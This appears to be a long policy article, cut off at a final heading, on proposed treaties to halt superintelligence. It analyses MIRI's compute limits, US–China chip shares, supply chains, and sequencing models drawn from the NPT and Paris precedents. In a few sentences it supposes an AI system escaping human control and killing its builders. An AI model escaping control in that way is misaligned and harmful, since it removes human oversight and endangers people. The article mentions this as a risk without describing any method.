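# Great-power participation and sequencing in proposed superintelligence treaties

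## What the proposed treaties would limit, and which states control the technology

A superintelligence treaty is a proposed international agreement to stop or strictly limit the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. As far as anyone knows, no such system exists, and no treaty of this kind is in force. Several groups have published drafts, but most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) work in the United States or China, and neither government has accepted binding limits on these developers.

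Drafters of superintelligence treaties tend to limit what goes into building a system rather than ban the finished system. Nobody can reliably predict when a system in training will become dangerous, so a treaty that waited for a test to detect superintelligence would act too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a worked example of a treaty that limits these inputs. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

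Their draft first limits large training runs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). It would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is below what the most advanced models used several years ago. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times that amount, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had by 2025 trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. The draft would let people keep using existing models but prohibit them from repeating the training that produced the best ones.

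The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs about 2×10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at its peak. Sixteen running at half that speed would take about two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²². The cap therefore makes the prohibition fairly hard to evade, but does little to prevent unmonitored training above the lower threshold.

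Restrictions on research are the most contentious part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 4×10²¹ in five years, below both thresholds. They therefore propose restricting work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, but not on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

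The drafters think a superintelligence treaty needs every capable state because a single project anywhere could cause the whole harm. Many other agreements do some good with partial membership; if half the world's emitters cut their emissions, the atmosphere warms less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The argument for including every capable state assumes that a superintelligence would endanger people far from the state that built it. It does not strictly require that the system escape control, since an obedient superintelligence in the hands of one government would alarm the others too. A reader who doubts both dangers has little reason to want the treaty. States without large stocks of chips can stay outside harmlessly for now, but fewer could do so if computing needs fell.

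### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A state usually joins a treaty by signing it and then ratifying it. When it signs, it endorses the text and takes on a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is its formal agreement to be bound. The US president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present consent, so the United States can go decades without ratifying a treaty it has signed. A state that took no part in the negotiations can instead accede, a single act with the same effect as signing and ratifying. Accession usually happens after the treaty has entered into force, according to the encyclopedia article on the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

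A treaty enters into force, and so binds its parties, usually once a stated number of states, or particular named ones, have ratified it. A state that ratifies early is not bound until then. Parties can leave if the text allows it. The draft that MIRI summarises requires twelve months' notice, during which the remaining members may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

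The proposed limits would not bind a state that stays out, because Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets rules for treaties, provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. A scholarly commentary on *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that it is not absolute. The United States has never ratified the Convention but treats much of it as law, so it would have difficulty denying that the rule protects states outside a treaty.

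Under Article 38, which *Session 11 VCLT Articles 39. and 40* reprints, a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, the unwritten law that grows from what states do out of a sense of legal duty. This exception is unlikely to bind the United States or China against their will. The International Court of Justice held in the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases that a treaty rule cannot quickly become custom without the practice of the states it specially affects. For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can also generally escape it.

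Members can still put pressure on a state outside the treaty. They can refuse to sell it chips, impose sanctions or, under the MIRI draft, take targeted cyber or military action. But a state that never consented has not given up its right to be free from attack. Members would need another legal basis for force, such as self-defence or a resolution of the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

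### Who holds the computing capacity

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 large AI systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the dataset's total performance and China about 15 percent. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, but Pilz and colleagues believe the split between countries is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in comparable data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

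Newer estimates track chips instead of buildings. The research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, as of October 2026, 72 percent of AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent.

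The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. Adding that to the 5 percent gives about 8 percent, which is close to the customs figure.

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a much higher figure for China at a conference in 2026, saying that it had 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 percent, as reported in Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). Wu appears to have meant all computing, not only AI chips, so his figures do not contradict the others. For a treaty about AI training, about 10 percent seems the best single estimate of China's share, though the true figure could be higher.

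Even a 10 percent share is a large number of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about a third of its estimate of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Running at half their peak speed, about 12,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling, in a hundred days. China has well over a hundred times that many on paper, but they are spread among many owners, much of the capacity serves users, and Huawei's chips tend to fall short of their rated speed. Still, Scher and colleagues are right that the danger to a treaty depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than anyone's share.

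According to the same customs figures, about 18 percent of AI compute is in neither country. American cloud companies own part of it, and Chinese companies rent some. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore counts chips that China can rent abroad as well as those on its soil. A data centre's location, owner and user can fall under three different governments, so a treaty would have to specify which one is responsible for the chips.

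The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They control only part of their country's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentator's survey, lists Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the Chinese developers whose models rank highly.

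American export policy could change the balance. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that US officials approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. However, the largest orders were still marked as unshipped when a congressional committee published the list.

### The chip supply chain

Limiting compute appeals to treaty drafters because so few companies can make the hardware. An AI chip combines a logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, with adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others.

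TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's logic dies on what the industry calls 3 nm and 5 nm processes (a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors). According to Epoch AI, TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands produces EUV machines in series. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* placed all three more than two generations ahead of their Chinese rival in late 2025.

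The Netherlands and South Korea could each interrupt the supply of new chips, though both have far less AI compute than either great power. Taiwan could too, but it could not easily join a treaty that included China, because it is not a member of the United Nations and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory.

China is trying to replicate every step of making AI chips. Huawei designs its own, but its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei's total computing power under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

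The Chinese chipmaker SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre on its best mass-production process, compared with about 224 million on the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. SMIC reaches this density without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which is slow and costly.

Even the DUV machines have come mostly from ASML. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai began mass-producing a domestic version in July 2026, with about five machines planned for that year and twenty for 2027. The machines need further testing and remain well behind ASML's.

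EUV is the harder problem. According to a Reuters investigation cited by Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not made working chips when Reuters reported on it. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. A Huawei executive has since confirmed that China is developing such a machine but gave no date, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Epoch AI expects no usable result before the 2030s. ASML's chief executive had said that China would need many years to build even a prototype, so outside forecasts of this programme deserve some distrust.

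For now, memory limits Huawei's chip output more than lithography does. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, is expanding fast, but only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use domestic high-bandwidth memory. With domestic memory alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. That would still be around a million H100-equivalents a year, made without relying on foreign memory suppliers.

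### Five answers to the question of who joins first

Some advocates want the United States and China to agree on terms first, then use their combined influence to bring in all other states. Others want one treaty open to all states from the start, but disagree over whether named states must ratify it before it enters into force. A third group wants willing states to conclude a treaty without the United States, China or both, and try to bring in the absent powers later. Supporters of reciprocal unilateral restraint want one side to adopt limits on its own before any treaty, and to keep or extend them if the other responds in kind. Others oppose binding limits for now and want the United States to keep its lead, and either negotiate later from a position of strength or not negotiate at all.

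## The case for a US–China agreement first

Supporters of a bilateral-first sequence start from the fact that a treaty between the United States and China alone would stop almost all frontier development at once, whereas one that included neither would barely affect it. One supporter is Guerreschi, president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of ten non-governmental organisations that campaigns for such a deal. He argues that even a perfect treaty with a hundred signatories would make no difference without Washington and Beijing. He also doubts that Xi Jinping would join a treaty that others led, and is sure that Donald Trump would not.

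Two states should find it easier to bargain and to monitor each other than a large group would. They have only one relationship to monitor, whereas ten states that all distrust one another have forty-five. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers and draws on older research that found rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake.

Finally, Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states through its influence, offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and, if those fail, sanctions. They present this as a judgement and do not argue for it at length. They also do not think two members would be enough for long. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years. The other capable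 states would therefore have to join, or lose the ability to compete, within about that time.

### How two governments would run the agreement

The agreement Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed version of this position. It is intended for worldwide membership, but Article III gives control to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. In a later summary, MIRI accepts that these two might permanently remain the only members.

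The Council would set policy and a budget funded by its members. It would approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where one party suspects another of cheating. It would also appoint, and could recall, the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking what they are used for and listing the training methods developers may use.

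The Council can act only by consensus. If the United States and China disagree about a proposal, it fails and the existing rules stand. Either country can also veto the technical body's decisions. The one exception is for emergencies, when the director-general can immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

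Under Article XIV, the Council must send any proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree. Other parties can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. They can also attend a review conference every three years. The Council may invite selected parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but the draft gives them no vote.

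Article IV requires written approval from both the United States and China before any training run above 10²² FLOP can begin. A government must report the run in advance and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computing involved. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site to check that the code uses only approved methods. Either country can refuse approval or demand changes.

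This rule would apply in every member state. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which MIRI compares to one at a well-funded university laboratory, could reach the reporting threshold in about a week. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model for two weeks could therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work, as it may for medicine or self-driving cars.

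Other governments could fairly object to being bound by rules that two foreign powers can rewrite. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China would dominate any AI agreement anyway, and that a small Council can respond faster as the technology changes. They leave open which other states might negotiate a seat. They expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, among others, to join only if the terms suit their interests.

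Their reply is a reasonable defence of a small Council, but it doesn't justify the amendment rule, which goes well beyond the nuclear precedents they cite. An amendment to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needs the votes of a majority of parties, including all the recognised nuclear powers, and then binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues also liken their Council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members and can decide by vote. A government that disliked an amendment to the MIRI agreement could withdraw, but only by giving up its large chip clusters. One fix would be to require the consent of, say, two-thirds of the other parties to any amendment while keeping both vetoes. This would slow down only fundamental changes, since the technical body handles the urgent ones.

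Guerreschi supports a treaty only if it also reduces the global concentration of power and wealth, and he notes that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than risk a worldwide authoritarian regime. Scher and colleagues think the gamble is the more authoritarian option, because as few as one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. Power would be less concentrated if it were held by two governments that can block each other. But this comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

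### What happens when the two disagree

A two-member Council that needs consensus will sometimes deadlock. How much this matters depends on the rule in dispute. Loosening the training limits would require both governments to agree, while either could stop a training run that worried it, so a deadlock on these points preserves the halt. Scher and colleagues count this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules.

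Deadlock is more dangerous when the rules need tightening. If better algorithms kept cutting computing needs by two-thirds a year despite the restrictions on research, the ceiling would have to fall as well. If one Council member refused to lower it for three years, a permitted run would by then achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today. The director-general's emergency power would help for only thirty days.

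The consensus rule is weakest against a violation by one of the two members. Under Article XI, a party accused of cheating must respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Council decides whether a violation took place. Read literally, the consensus rule means that if China or the United States were accused, it would have to agree that it had cheated.

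The history of the Baruch Plan suggests that the United States and China would probably join a treaty only if each could veto enforcement. The plan, after which Guerreschi's coalition is named, was a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. It would have denied the permanent members of the UN Security Council a veto over punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan failed.

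Scher and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by having each power verify the other's compliance independently, using its own intelligence services as well as inspectors. The main deterrent to cheating would then be the prospect that the other power would find out and resume development.

Gan models how long that prospect could deter two rivals from cheating. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind have both agreed to pause. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen position, so the leader would have roughly that long to detect the breach and respond. But the model assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. If the follower waited two years to resume work, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

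A shorter response time requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the response time falls below about 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the pause is worth. Cooperation remains possible for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but is never possible if it costs twice as much. Verified safety research on both sides would extend cooperation in the main example to 25.5 months.

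These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real countries. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in, which some scholars think is the main reason arms control is rare. Even when cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so neither side has reason to stop unless it expects the other to stop too.

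Still, the mechanism matters for the MIRI agreement, which might have to last for decades while existing chips keep running and new ones enter monitored facilities. The deadline in Gan's model comes from growing compute, so a treaty that froze the number of chips would remove it. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a country that broke out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and accepted a shorter warning time.

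### The arrangement for Taiwan

The agreement would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, even though Taiwan could not easily sign it alongside Beijing. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan is not formally a party to that treaty today, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan would make a similar declaration for the AI agreement and open its chip factories to routine and challenge inspections.

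The nuclear arrangement has worked since 1971, so the legal device is sound, but the politics would be harder this time. Beijing joined the NPT two decades after the arrangement began and never had to negotiate it. Under the AI agreement, Beijing would be a founding member of the Council that oversees the inspectors, while Taiwan would have no seat. Taiwan's government might see inspections of its most valuable industry as a way for Beijing to gain influence, and Beijing might object to any document that treated Taiwan like a state. Taiwan remains a sensitive issue between the American and Chinese leaders. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan when they met in November 2026. Using inspectors from third countries might help, though Washington and Beijing would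 still control the body that employed them.

### From a joint declaration to a treaty

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. In an appendix, they describe six stages that could lead to the agreement and go beyond it. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese heads of state jointly renounce certain uses of AI, promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. The pledge would build on a 2024 US–Chinese understanding that limits the role of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. Each government also starts tracking its own chips, discloses some of the results and funds research on verification.

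The second stage adds secure channels between senior officials. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware these run on and where their data centres are. They also warn each other before major training runs, but they don't share algorithms or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system). Other countries begin to disclose information voluntarily.

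In the third stage, the United States and China lead negotiations on the limits while testing methods for verifying them on each other. The agreement takes effect in the fourth. The fifth is a long period of work on making superintelligence safe and dealing with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. In the sixth, the world builds superintelligence using what it has learned. The agreement has no expiry date, but its drafters intend a long pause, not a permanent ban.

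The early stages require little of either government and would be useful even if no treaty followed. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding, and counting chips now will give a more reliable figure than counting them after governments have had reason to hide them. By late 2026 the two governments had taken steps of roughly this kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. According to the American account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

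The hard step is moving from the second stage to the third. A government gives up little by exchanging information, but a ban on large training runs would take away the main business of some of its most valuable companies. The earlier stages don't guarantee that governments will be willing to impose one. MIRI suggests that the will could come from a crisis or near miss, from public pressure, or from leaders who come to understand the danger better. Any of these could happen, but if the plan depends on them, only the text and the verification methods can be prepared in advance.

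Other advocates of a bilateral start have tried to make this step smaller. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, written soon after Washington and Beijing temporarily cut tariffs on each other, argued that they should build on their trade talks and sign a conditional treaty. Its limits would apply only when AI models came too close to posing a global threat, as judged by an international network of AI safety institutes enlarged to include China. The article argued that Beijing would benefit because controls on computing power would apply equally to both sides after a deal, replacing the export controls that the United States imposes alone.

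A conditional treaty would be easier to sign because it requires little at first. Its weakness is that the condition depends on the kind of advance warning that Scher and colleagues think nobody can give. The two governments would also need verification ready before the limits applied, so they would have to start counting and inspecting chips early anyway.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a slower build-up under joint supervision. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause in 2035, when AI systems match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the plan's linchpin in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the recommended deal would include all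 major powers, with a verified slowdown between the United States and China. The plan's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or both.

The strategy of Guerreschi's coalition is to persuade about a dozen people who might influence Trump, including JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon. Guerreschi largely assumes Xi's interest because Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance. That is a weak basis for the plan, because a leader can want international rules on AI without being willing to halt his own country's development, especially when his country is behind.

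### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, offers another argument for an early bilateral deal, one that does not depend on fear of losing control of AI. They suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. Both should prefer this to racing, they argue, because a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything.

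A guaranteed 20 percent of the prize and a 20 percent chance of all of it give the same share on average. The guarantee is better only if the first part of the prize matters more than the rest, as it would for a government that mainly wants to survive. If a government values a share at its square root, for example, the guaranteed 20 percent is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. It would accept a guaranteed share as low as 4 percent instead of the gamble, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

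This leaves room for a deal even if both sides are overconfident. Suppose Washington thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and Beijing thinks it has a 40 percent chance. If they cared only about their average share, together they would demand 120 percent and could not agree. With square-root values, Washington would accept as little as 64 percent and Beijing 16 percent, which leaves 20 percent to bargain over.

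The argument works best while the outcome is uncertain, but the United States already has a large lead in AI compute. If Washington thought its chance of winning was 95 percent, it would insist on about 90 percent of the prize, even if it valued each share at the square root of its size. Its advisers might also reject the assumption that the last part of the prize is worth so little, since China might one day use its share to challenge the United States. This shift in bargaining power is a good reason to negotiate early, but the stronger side has less reason to sign with each year that it stays ahead.

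MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share. The other side could not enforce the promise to do so. A halt avoids this problem because neither side gets the decisive advantage and each can respond if the other cheats. But a halt also denies both sides the benefits of winning. Their argument therefore supports a halt only if both governments care more about not losing than about winning, or believe that the winner might lose control of its superintelligence.

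Countries other than the United States and China have almost no chance of winning the race, so by the same reasoning they would gain most from a guaranteed share. A deal between only those two countries would give the others nothing unless the two chose to include them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is the best-known case of two rival powers settling the core of a treaty and then bringing in most of the world. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. They had already settled their main dispute, over whether West Germany could share control of NATO's nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in March 1970, and now has 191 parties.

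Other countries did change the text before it opened for signature. States without nuclear weapons got the nuclear powers to commit to negotiating disarmament in good faith and to stronger guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. They also replaced the unlimited duration in the 1967 drafts with an initial term of 25 years. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) describes access to nuclear power as compensation for giving up the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could write the central prohibition alone, but they had to offer other states something to accept it. The MIRI agreement offers access to monitored AI infrastructure, which may be worth less to a state that hoped to build its own industry.

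The NPT's membership grew too slowly for the treaty to be a reassuring model for AI. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, although both were American allies. China and France, which had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty was written, joined only in 1992. Waiting did them little harm, and they gave up little by joining, because the treaty recognised them as nuclear powers and let them keep their arsenals. A country close to building superintelligence would have to stop when it joined, so it would have more reason to stay out. The MIRI estimate leaves a couple of years to bring in such a country, whereas France and China joined the NPT 22 years after it entered into force.

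India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. There would probably be more nuclear powers without the treaty, and most people consider it a success for that reason. Scher and colleagues could not accept a few such exceptions for superintelligence, because they regard a single superintelligent system in a state outside the agreement as comparable to a full-scale nuclear war.

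The agreement would therefore deny outsiders AI chips and allow members, as a last resort, to attack facilities that were developing superintelligence. The measures would also have to cover people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to restricted research. Most of them presumably work for developers in the United States and China, and if those two countries stopped first, some might move to a country that had not joined.

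The NPT also placed fewer limits on its sponsors than a superintelligence treaty would. The United States and the Soviet Union mainly restricted other countries and kept their own weapons. They limited their own arsenals in separate bilateral treaties, which took much longer to negotiate. The START treaty of 1991, which cut both sides' long-range nuclear forces, took nine years of intermittent talks. The NPT is therefore evidence that two great powers can recruit others to a rule that suits them both. START is better evidence that they can restrain themselves, but nine years would be far too long if superintelligence is close.

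The MIRI agreement would require the two powers to limit themselves and everyone else at the same time. This is fairer than the NPT in one respect, since an American company would face the same training limits as a Brazilian one. Scher also thinks self-restraint should be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would also kill its builders. That is a strong reason to stop, but only for a government that believes it would lose control.

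### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change followed a faster sequence. In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's emissions would peak around 2030. Most other countries had submitted their own pledges by the time negotiators adopted the agreement in Paris in December 2015.

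The Paris Agreement could enter into force only when at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined. The United States and China accounted for about 38 percent of emissions in the official count. In March 2016, they announced that both would sign the agreement on the first possible day, and in September they formally joined it together. India and the European Union followed within five weeks. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption.

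Besides setting an example, the joint move by the United States and China made it easier for the agreement to take effect. Without them, countries responsible for almost nine-tenths of the remaining emissions would have had to join. Their early entry also removed a common excuse for waiting, since neither of the two largest emitters could still point to the other. A superintelligence treaty might benefit in the same way, because governments and companies in each country often cite the other country as the reason they cannot slow down.

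But the Paris Agreement only partly supports the bilateral-first position. Nearly two hundred states negotiated the text through the United Nations, while the United States and China made agreement easier. This looks more like a great-power deal inside an open negotiation than a bilateral treaty that others join later. That approach might suit AI better than the MIRI design, since other countries would have helped write the rules.

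The Paris Agreement grew quickly partly because it required so little. Each country chose its own target, and there is no penalty for missing it. Obama could therefore join without the Senate's consent, which he would have been unlikely to get. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, and it did in November 2020. It rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026. A president might commit the United States to an AI agreement in the same way, but a halt that binds American companies for decades would probably need support in Congress to outlast the president who signed it.

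China and almost all the other parties stayed in the Paris Agreement after each American departure, and their emissions cuts still did some good. An American departure would do more damage to a halt on frontier AI, because the United States would have more computing power than all the other members combined.

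## The case for one open treaty, and rules on who must ratify first

Some advocates want a superintelligence treaty to begin as one text open to every state, like the Paris Agreement, which nearly two hundred states negotiated together. If superintelligence could kill people everywhere, every government has a stake in the rules, and governments tend to accept rules more readily when they helped write them. An open treaty would also bring in the Netherlands and South Korea early, and the chip industry depends on both. But large negotiations are slow, and they have to settle which states must ratify before the treaty binds anyone, a question that a two-country deal can avoid.

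### A treaty with one vote for each state

The most detailed design for an open treaty is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft's main limits on training runs and chip clusters match those of Scher and colleagues, and the two drafts differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

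In the book's draft treaty, a conference of all parties meets at least once a year to set policy and adopt the budget, with one vote per party. The conference also elects ten members of a fifteen-seat Executive Council. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). They cannot lose their seats, but they have no veto. The Council decides most matters by majority, but it needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the Director-General or to exempt an activity, such as medical research, from the training limits.

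Eight votes would therefore be enough to order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre, and the government concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. It could reject individual inspectors, and it would not have to accept more than twenty such inspections a year unless a majority of the Council raised the limit.

A majority could also loosen the treaty. If the Director-General proposed a higher training ceiling, a majority of the Council members present could adopt it. The quorum is ten, so six votes might be enough. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, either the United States or China could block such a change. Majority voting stops one power from obstructing enforcement, but it also lets a few states weaken the halt. The drafters could fix this by requiring a larger majority to loosen a limit than to tighten it.

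The book's draft requires a third of the parties to support considering an amendment to the main text, and then lets any single party defeat it. Every member, not just the United States and China, would therefore have a veto over changes to the treaty's basic rules.

The United States and China have already accepted a council without vetoes, the 41-member council of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The drafters cite that convention's inspectorate as a precedent. But American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Chemical weapons also mattered far less to either country than AI does now. The precedent shows that both countries might sign a superintelligence treaty without vetoes, but it is weak evidence that they would obey a vote they had lost.

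### *A Narrow Path* and the problem of one text for every political system

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies more heavily on national regulators. Its first phase is a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Each country would have a regulator that licenses AI development, largely according to how much computing is used in training. The regulator could shut down projects, revoke licences and dissolve companies, and is meant to be adequately independent of political decision-makers. Later phases would build international institutions and then a way to develop advanced AI safely.

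Independent regulators would be hard to create in China, where the Communist Party directs the agencies that supervise business. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised financial regulation in public. An agency powerful enough to stop a huge share sale when the leadership wants might be just as quick to approve a training run that the leadership wanted.

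Local officials could also protect a successful AI company, because their careers depend partly on economic growth. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Companies could try to evade the licensing limits by training several models below the threshold and merging them later.

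These objections apply more to the plan's choice of regulator than to a treaty with China. China's civil nuclear regulators also work within Party-led ministries, yet the IAEA inspects Chinese facilities alongside them. A treaty meant for every political system would do better to specify what foreign inspectors must be able to check and let each government organise its own agencies. The book's draft is closer to this, because it requires a domestic agency to enforce the research limits without requiring that agency to be independent, and international staff would monitor the chips directly.

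No choice of regulator would help if the national leadership itself decided to cheat or leave. China will have less to lose from leaving as it makes more of its own chips. The United States already has less to lose, and it has left treaties that became inconvenient, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which it withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences.

### When the drafts would take effect

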